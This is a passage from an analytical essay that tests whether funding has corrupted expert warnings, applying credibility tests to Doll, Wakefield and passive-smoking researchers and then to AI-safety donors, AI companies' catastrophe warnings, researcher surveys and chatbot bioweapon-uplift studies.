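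Doll's private papers prove that he concealed the payments, but not that he doubted what he wrote. We have no clear statement of his views on these chemicals from before Monsanto hired him. His defenders point to 1955, when he published evidence that asbestos workers had a much higher risk of lung cancer, even though the company that had given him the data tried to stop him. That was brave, but it happened long before he worked for Monsanto, and Monsanto had no stake in the result. Peto said Doll gave his fees to an Oxford college. If so, greed is an unlikely motive, but he could still have felt loyal to a long-standing client.

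### Wakefield and the lawyers

In February 1998 Wakefield, a researcher at the Royal Free Hospital in London, published an article with twelve colleagues in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel trouble and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them blamed the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The article stated that it had not proved a link, but Wakefield told reporters that children should have separate vaccines instead. Since 1996 a lawyer preparing a case against the vaccine's makers had been paying him, and the payments eventually came to more than £400,000. Some of the children's families were involved in the case. Readers did not know about the payments or the families' involvement until the journalist Brian Deer began to expose them in 2004.

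Wakefield would have done quite well on the prior-position test. By 1995 he had already published research suggesting that measles vaccine might cause bowel disease, and this was a reason for the lawyer to hire him. But his claim about autism came after the money, so his earlier view was not specific enough to clear him.

His supporters also cite what he lost. He left the Royal Free in 2001, and in 2010 the British medical regulator found him guilty of dishonesty and struck him off. But these were penalties that came years after he made the claim, when he already had a devoted following in the United States, not losses he chose when he made it.

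The tests of fact did better. Most vaccine experts rejected Wakefield's advice at once. In 2002 a Danish study of 537,303 children found no more autism among those who had received MMR. Ten of his co-authors withdrew their support for the interpretation in 2004, but he went on defending it. Damaging records took longer to emerge. A former student in his laboratory testified in 2007 that he had told Wakefield before publication that tests had found no measles virus in the children. In 2011 Deer compared the article with the children's medical records and reported that five of the 12 had shown signs of developmental problems before the vaccine.

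### Where the tests misled

| Test | Enstrom and Kabat on passive smoking | Doll on chemicals | Wakefield on MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Longer ties than disclosed, no sign of disbelief | Hidden payments, no sign of disbelief | Fails, but only after nine years or more |
| Prior-position | Kabat mostly passes, Enstrom does not | Unclear | Seems to pass, misleadingly |
| Against-interest | Little evidence | Passes on asbestos, which is a different question | Seems to pass, misleadingly |
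| Refuted-claims | Disputed for lung cancer, doubtful for heart disease | Wrong on dioxin, mostly right on vinyl chloride | Fails from 2002 |
| Independent-agreement | Fails on whether it kills, partly passes on how many | Passed on dioxin in 1985, failed by 1997 | Fails from the start |

The prior-position and against-interest tests were falsely reassuring about Wakefield. They are also the easiest to use during a live dispute, because they need only dates and a public record. A listener in a hurry will be tempted to rely on them, though a sincere crank or a dishonest person with an old obsession can pass both.

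The independent-agreement test can also be applied early, and it gave the right answer on Wakefield. It would have misled anyone who applied it to dioxin in 1985, because the Australian inquiry had reached the same conclusion as Doll. Early agreement may only mean that nobody has done the decisive study yet.

The refuted-claims test has to wait for a study that can settle the claim. Denmark's national health registers made such a study possible within four years of Wakefield's article, but researchers have been arguing about passive smoking and lung cancer since 1981. The documents test can take decades. Doll's ties came out 21 years after his letter, and only because he had left his papers to a library.

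False alarms most often come from treating any embarrassing record as a failure of the documents test, as happened with the climate scientists' emails. Critics could misread Enstrom's letter and Doll's contract in the same way, but Doll's contract is no reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer.

### How to combine them

Counting how many tests someone passes would be a mistake. In 1998 there were no damaging documents against Wakefield, he had a record of earlier concern, he seemed willing to defy his profession, and no decisive study contradicted his claim. He would have passed four of the five tests, and only the one he failed would have given the right result.

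The results of the documents, prior-position and against-interest tests also overlap, because all three mainly concern whether the speaker is sincere and independent. A sincere person tends to pass all three, so a listener learns less from the third pass than from the first.

Passing these three tests can also raise a listener's belief only so far. In the food additive example, the independent toxicologist's word raised a listener's belief that the additive was safe from 50% to 80%, and the captured employee's word raised it to 52%. Suppose a listener thinks a funded speaker is equally likely to resemble either one. Her word should raise the listener's belief to about 62%. If she passes the three tests so well that the listener is 90% sure she is independent, the belief should rise to about 75%. Even if the listener were certain of her independence, it would rise only to 80%, because honest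 experts make mistakes.

The refuted-claims and independent-agreement tests can go past that limit because they bear on the claim itself, so they should usually outweigh the others. Wakefield's long-standing concern about the measles vaccine counts for almost nothing against data on half a million Danish children. When these two tests give no answer or conflicting answers, as they still do on how many people passive smoking kills, the other three can help a listener decide how much weight to give someone's word, but they can't settle the question.

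A listener should also identify which of the four charges the accuser is making before choosing the tests. Ash accused Enstrom and Kabat of deceit on weak evidence. There is strong evidence that the industry selected them, and the remedy for that is to look at the rest of the research. Anyone who does so can still use Enstrom and Kabat's death rates and leave out their opinion that the danger is unproven, as the WHO agency's experts did.

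## Have donors bought the people who warn about AI?

Neither side disputes that a few rich people pay for much of the work on AI catastrophe done outside AI companies, or that several of these donors have ties to Anthropic. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### Fellows, think tanks and undisclosed donors

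Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced how this money reached Congress. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government. By late 2023 Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation, and another was working for Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require AI companies to get licences. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. A senator's aide who consulted a Horizon fellow, a RAND researcher and someone from Georgetown might have thought she was hearing three independent opinions, although Open Philanthropy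 had helped fund all three.

Open Philanthropy's leaders also had personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

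Some of the safety side's money in the 2026 elections came from anonymous donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the safety network, had given super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors it would not name. Anthropic had by then given the nonprofit $20 million on condition that none of it was used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. The main industry super PAC, Leading the Future, names all its direct donors, but it funds a separate group that does not. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in the Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's harms.

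Some accusers use much larger numbers. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a Bull Moose Project report, which said that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy calls the article deceptive. By the Post's account, only about $611 million of the $5.9 billion went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. The $37.8 billion matches an estimate in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept a promise to donate 80% of their wealth. That promise names no recipients, so nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety and how much to other causes, such as malaria nets.

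### The funder's reply

An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Politico that many of its grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Horizon's director said the fellowship did not exist to pursue particular policies.

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser went further, writing online that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He said grantees regularly criticised the leading AI companies and should do so more often. A colleague had collected examples. When a reader questioned whether one journalist on the list had received Open Philanthropy money, the colleague checked again, and Muehlhauser admitted that two journalists from the same publication had been listed by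 mistake.

Grantees' criticism of AI companies is a good answer to the charge that donors are paying for publicity for Anthropic, but a weak answer to the charge that they are paying for alarm. Muehlhauser himself thinks the companies are creating enormous risks, so a grantee who calls OpenAI reckless is agreeing with the funder. Grantees who think the danger is small are much better evidence that donors don't require a particular opinion.

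### What the private records show

Reporters have found some embarrassing documents. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that Horizon's fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". A year later, spokespeople for both organisations told Politico that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because Open Philanthropy also wrote in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. But the spokespeople left out the wording about shared interests, which readers would have wanted to know about.

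In April 2023, the month RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study AI risks, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed members of another donor's network a detailed plan for licensing AI companies. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the email's recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not final.

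These records show that the funder looked for people who shared its interests and that a researcher lobbied discreetly. They contain no sign that anyone involved privately thought the danger was invented. Alstott's email is, if anything, mild evidence that he believed in it, since he was privately urging the same policy that RAND's chief executive later recommended in public. Public First Action's anonymous donors are a reason to trust that organisation less about its money, just as Folta's denial was a reason to trust him less about his, but an anonymous donor can be sincere.

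But nobody has searched the grantees' files the way lawyers searched the cigarette makers' files, so the lack of a damaging memo is only weak evidence that donors haven't bought the grantees.

### Which came first, the worry or the grants?

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than the grants. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would eventually take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

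Some researchers were surveying experts about the danger of AI before Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grants in the second half of the 2010s. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The 170 who replied, about three in ten of those invited, put the chance that superintelligence would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford later received large grants from Open Philanthropy, but those grants could not have been the reason it formed its view.

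Muehlhauser has said that since 2010 he has thought superintelligence would probably kill or disempower everyone if people built it under anything like current conditions. He ran a nonprofit devoted to this danger before he joined Open Philanthropy, so the foundation did not buy his opinion. But his career depended on other people taking the danger seriously long before the foundation hired him, and it is unclear when that motive began.

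The evidence best fits the charge of selection, which misled heart researchers when companies funded researchers with convenient methods. The 2022 fellowship document describes a funder looking for people who shared its interests. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving directs 30 to 40 percent of all AI safety funding, but the estimate is rough because the newsletter uses the same $336 million for two different totals. It quotes the founder of a small research group that closed after Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million request: there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Muehlhauser has acknowledged that Moskovitz's foundation did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of conservative AI policy work, though he said other donors paid for that work.

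How much this matters depends on whether people with other opinions can be heard. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University both told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from the harm AI already does. Both have university posts and had access to policymakers. Sceptics who oppose regulation have wealthy investors behind them. But an academic with a grant to study discrimination by algorithms can't pay for staff in senators' offices, so money probably did change what senators heard most often in 2023.

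### What the warners gave up

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20% and had previously thought general AI was decades away. Hinton was 75 and could afford to retire, so leaving cost him little money. His change of mind is better evidence of his sincerity than his resignation is, because it meant accepting that his life's work might prove disastrous.

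Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a clearer sacrifice. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the clause after journalists exposed it, and he kept his shares. He later gained a large audience as the head of a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. He could not have counted on either outcome when he refused.

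Jacob Coxon's financial loss is harder to estimate. He left Anthropic with no vested shares after it had filed to go public, so he may have given up a great deal. The Daily Wire pointed out that he had been there for five months at most, and mocked the idea that an entry-level employee could be a whistleblower. Because his stay was short, he gave up future pay rather than years of savings. It also limited what he could have learned at Anthropic, but Joe Benton, a safety researcher who still worked there, called his account "broadly accurate".

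None of these three was living on a donor's grant when he decided to speak. Their sacrifices are evidence that some people who know AI well sincerely fear it, and that donors did not create that fear. We learn much less from them about a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy. A grantee speaks against interest by reaching a conclusion that the funder won't like.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, has to some extent acted against its main funder's interests. That funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, though Anthropic still ranks first. The cuts count in SaferAI's favour, but a sceptic could reasonably reply that the ranking matters more to Anthropic than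 the score. Transformer also published an article that embarrassed the safety movement by drawing attention to the anonymous donors, even though its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

Grantees do have something to lose. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that had received about $25 million in total from Open Philanthropy, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The drop may only mean that one grant ended before another began. But anyone who runs such an organisation knows how much depends on one funding decision, and may hesitate to annoy the people who make it.

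### Can chatbots help someone make a biological weapon?

One of the most frequent warnings about AI is that chatbots materially help people who want to make biological weapons. Researchers can test this claim, unlike the claim that AI might one day kill everyone.

In 2023 the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and received worrying answers, but there was no comparison group using only a search engine. Even so, Alstott testified to a Senate panel that September about catastrophic risks from AI, especially biological ones. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

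Controlled studies followed in January 2024. RAND had teams plan a fictional attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 100 people, half of them biologists. Those with access to its model did slightly better, but not by enough to rule out chance.

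These results don't rule out a real effect, because small studies can miss one. Suppose that 10% of people could complete some task with the internet alone and that a chatbot doubled this to 20%. A trial with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. But the studies did show that anyone who said in 2023 that chatbots were already giving substantial help had gone beyond the evidence. RAND deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own researcher's recent warning to Congress look premature, even though it had taken $10 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity research.

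The models then improved, and during 2025 several AI companies released new ones with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to beginners. In December of that year the British government's AI Security Institute reported that beginners were much more likely to write workable laboratory plans with a model's help than with the internet alone. But in a randomised trial published in February 2026, about 150 beginners worked in a real laboratory for several weeks, and those with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole set of tasks than those without, though they seemed to get further on some steps. The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

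So the warnings were wrong, or at least early, about the chatbots of 2023, and partly right about what would come next. Whether someone passes the refuted-claims test depends on which version they repeated and when. People who said in late 2024 that chatbots had already made bioweapons easy to build were ignoring the best studies available, but those studies did not refute the claim that the danger was growing and needed regular testing. Sceptics who treated the 2024 studies as final made the opposite mistake.

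Advocates still tend to state the claim loosely. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a group that polls Americans about AI, describes supporters of regulation as arguing that the abilities now speeding up drug discovery also lower the barrier to biological weapons. That is plausible, but a listener should ask how much lower the barrier is, for whom, and compared with what.

### Do researchers without the funding agree?

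In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which said that reducing the risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy had given the Center $5.2 million the year before. Accusers can fairly say the donor's money helped publicise the statement, but it did not pay most of the signatories, who included Hinton and the heads of the leading AI companies.

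Surveys are a better test of whether the concern extends beyond the donors' grantees. In a recent survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies and have never had a grant from Coefficient Giving. But survey results also depend on who replies, how the question is worded and who asks it.

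People who worry about a danger are more likely to answer surveys about it. If 35% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and they were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a survey would find that 52% of respondents held this view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates the problem. People who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard University gave a median risk estimate of 40% to 60% before it began. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a very similar question was 5%.

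That 2023 survey, by a group called AI Impacts, had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts has had grants from Open Philanthropy, so the funder of much of the advocacy also supported the group behind the most widely quoted evidence of expert agreement. Critics also complain, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that asking people for the probability of extinction encourages them to see it as a serious possibility. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. The exact wording therefore made little difference, but all four questions prompted people to think about an extreme disaster.

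A team at University College London avoided this by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the results, and the team's answer to the title's question was that the survey "suggests not". Responsible AI UK depends on British public money, not on the donors behind AI safety. But the team's question has its own bias, because it asks only for the greatest worry. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry more about misinformation, which she sees every day. She would count as concerned in one survey and unconcerned in the other.

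The two results are compatible. Many AI researchers think there is a small but serious chance of catastrophe, but for most of them it is not the main concern. The people donors support are more worried. In a February 2026 survey, taken before a conference, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of AI safety and related risks gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. This is what we would expect if donors and the field's own recruiting select people who are already alarmed. A senator who hears mainly from such people will get an exaggerated idea of how worried the average researcher is, even if they are all honest.

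Some well-known researchers outside the grant-funded groups are just as worried. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

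The four estimates are not independent. The four men specialise in AI safety, have worked at a handful of companies and know many of the same arguments, and Christiano's research group once had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Climate scientists could check one another's findings with satellites, weather balloons and ocean thermometers. AI researchers have no comparable instruments for measuring the chance of extinction, so although their agreement is good evidence that the fear is not confined to people whom donors pay, it is much weaker evidence that 10%, or any other figure, is right.

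## Are AI companies warning of danger to win customers or favourable rules?

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman sell the technology they warn about rather than living on grants, so their critics make a different accusation, that talk of catastrophe is good for business. Some think the warnings advertise the product. Others think the warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, or help the biggest companies get rules that suit them.

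### Hype, distraction and capture

Some warnings come with a sales pitch. In August 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, published an open letter predicting that AI-driven cyberattacks would become far more common. They asked governments to fund cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to "capable defensive AI", which some of the signatories sell. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen replied that a threat this serious should also mean binding rules for the companies, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. The attacks may well be coming, but a company that sells the defence would probably predict them either way, so its prediction is weak evidence.

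Warning of extinction is a strange way to sell software. Two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that "this isn't just marketing hype", because the insiders believe what they say. He added that their belief was no reason for anyone else to agree.

The distraction charge comes mainly from people who work on present harms. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that cigarette makers met evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives "shift attention towards potential threats". His evidence is mostly about timing. Before 2023, he writes, officials in Washington and Brussels who discussed AI risk meant proven problems such as discrimination. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called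 for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call observed the moratorium. By September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating a warning about extinction and praising the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a plan, and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and used it.

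Musk's conduct fits this account, since he set up his own AI company, xAI, in the same month that he signed the letter. But a nonprofit organised the letter, and many of the signatories were academics. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates present harms such as discrimination and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Concern about future dangers seems to have added to the companies' obligations, some of which they lobbied against. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how the public responds to headlines about existential risk, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. The headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Legislators, who have limited time, might react differently.

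The best-known accusation of regulatory capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). As a venture capitalist, Sacks had an interest too.

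Regulatory capture can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence for making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands, and sincere fear could have those effects.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) called all these accusations "clearly false". He has a position to defend, because he helped Daniel Kokotajlo and others write *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how AI could end in catastrophe. He gives three reasons: experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and plots like these would be "incredibly dumb".

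The surveys of AI researchers broadly support Alexander's point about outside experts, but his examples fit it less well. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's top prize with Yann LeCun, was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton had worked at Google for a decade until he resigned in 2023. Alexander also notes that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This is the kind of funding accusation Alexander argues against, and LeCun was dismissing these fears long before he founded the company.

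Still, the outside experts make it very hard to believe that AI companies invented the danger. They also make the companies' word less important, because a listener who doubts Amodei's motives can get the same warning from Bengio, who has no AI products to sell.

Alexander has good evidence about Amodei. A 62-page record shows that on 27 October 2013 Amodei discussed the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei was a biophysicist at the time and didn't work in AI until 2014, so money from an AI company can't explain his concern. But Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky also took part, and both were later at Open Philanthropy and Anthropic, which shows how small the circle was in which Amodei formed his views.

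His favoured remedy is nearly as old. In a 2017 interview, when he worked at OpenAI, he feared that companies would race each other and neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate. He proposed much the same thing in September 2026, but by then he ran one of the leading companies, and a company in the lead has more to gain from a rule that slows everybody down.

Altman's record is less consistent. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he said governments should regulate its development. In May 2023 he asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In late 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have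 required safety plans for the largest models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he again favoured slower development.

These dates show that Altman didn't write the 2015 warning to promote OpenAI's products, since there weren't any. They don't rule out a commercial motive for his later positions. He asked for licences when OpenAI was ahead, and opposed requiring approval once it had more to lose from a delay. He may have had honest reasons, because the models, the competition and the government all changed in those two years. But we learn very little from his position in either year about whether licensing is a good idea.

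The weakest of Alexander's three claims is that a corporate plot would be dumb. Businesses do make foolish plans, and fear can help them in ways other than sales. When OpenAI was a small nonprofit, the danger of leaving AI to Google was its best argument to donors and recruits. Still, there is some evidence for Alexander's claim. The warnings have made Anthropic powerful enemies. Kayser-Bril himself points out that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that warning of catastrophe doesn't attract customers. Most of the big technology companies that profit from AI haven't tried it either, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have both said they aren't worried.

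Alexander's three reasons also concern only the warnings. Someone can sincerely fear a technology for thirteen years and then draft a bill that protects his own company. Philip Morris told the truth when it finally acknowledged that smoking was deadly, but the law it supported still helped Marlboro.

### What OpenAI's founders said in private

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and the case made public emails and other records from the company's first years. No other AI company has had so much of its early correspondence released.

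In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman that they all wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controls a machine as capable as humans. These emails match the founders' public statements at the time. They are weaker evidence of the founders' sincerity than they appear, because Musk was famously afraid of AI and was the main source of money, so anyone seeking his funding would have written the same thing.

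Some of the records are less flattering. OpenAI presented its openness as a public benefit, but in January 2016 Sutskever told the other founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He thought sharing everything was right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup." In a private journal from 2017, Brockman wondered what would get him to a billion dollars. He had no reason to impress anyone there, so the journal is good evidence that he was thinking about money, though someone who wants to be rich can also be afraid of AI.

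Alexander quotes a 2026 New Yorker report that Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps by forming a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He recalled that Brockman kept returning to the question of how to raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of conflict between a safety faction under Amodei and a business faction under Brockman, which Brockman's side usually won. This is one side's memory of a bitter quarrel, but Hedley gave the presentation before Amodei had his own company to protect.

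None of this shows that a founder who warned about AI in public thought the danger was imaginary. The tobacco files contradicted what the companies told smokers. The people in OpenAI's files seem to have been both worried and ambitious, and they disagreed about which should come first. The files are much better evidence of what Altman believed in 2015 than of what he believed in 2023. Nobody has searched Anthropic's files in the same way.

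### GPT-2 and the ninety per cent

Most of the companies' warnings are about the future and can't be checked yet. One exception is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent paragraphs. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model but released only a much smaller version, for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Headlines called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity.

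GPT-2 did not produce the feared flood of fake text, so the worry about that model proved exaggerated. Two students at Brown University built and released a similar model that August, and OpenAI published the full version in November, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But OpenAI had said from the start that it wasn't sure withholding the model was right, and had called the decision an experiment. It then released the model in stages, watched what happened and reported the results within nine months. That was a much better response than Gilles-Éric Séralini's to criticism of his rat study.

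The episode doesn't show whether the company was sincere. It got far more press by holding the model back than it would have by releasing it, and from 2020 it charged customers for access to GPT-3 while keeping that model private. Caution and profit were now both reasons to keep a model private, so outsiders can't tell from the policy which one was behind it. Alexander reports that Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release, which makes caution the more likely motive in his case.

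Amodei has also made forecasts that make his company's products sound more impressive. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. That hadn't happened across the industry by September. In 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies, so he was right about the trend but too early. One error in his company's favour is weak evidence of bias, and forecasters without a stake have made larger errors by underestimating AI.

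### Slowing down alone

Anthropic has done some things that seem to go against its commercial interests. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation. No incident had prompted the delay, but the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead.

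Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, and will try waiting 14 days before using each new one in research on improving later models. She notes that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. This timing can be read either way. News of a delay was unlikely to please new shareholders, but it came too late to affect the sale of shares to them.

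Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of progress, because its other research continued. Better security also protects its most valuable property from theft, so some delay would be worthwhile even to an owner who cared only about money. And by early December, only part of the delay had passed. But nobody had forced Anthropic to delay, and its rivals hadn't promised to do the same. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than anything Altman or Amodei has said, since a company that was merely advertising would have no reason to hold back the product.

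The six-week delay may do little to make anyone safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates its effect for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs. The project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Keeping to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose, would postpone it by about two months. These are uncertain estimates from people who want a much longer pause than Amodei does. A measure can cost a company a good deal and still achieve little, so the delay counts in favour of Amodei's honesty but doesn't show that Anthropic has made AI development safe.

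### Slowing down together

When companies slow down together, it is much harder to tell what they are giving up. Suppose two AI companies each earn $12 billion a year and spend $10 billion of it training new models, for fear of falling behind, so each makes $2 billion. If one halves its training budget alone and loses half its customers to the other, it earns $6 billion, spends $5 billion and makes $1 billion. If both halve their budgets, neither loses customers and each makes $7 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might make less by slowing down alone and much more by persuading its rivals to join it, whether or not AI is dangerous.

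Amodei acknowledged part of this in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give safety work more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as an argument for the plan, but it is also a reason not to count his support as a sacrifice.

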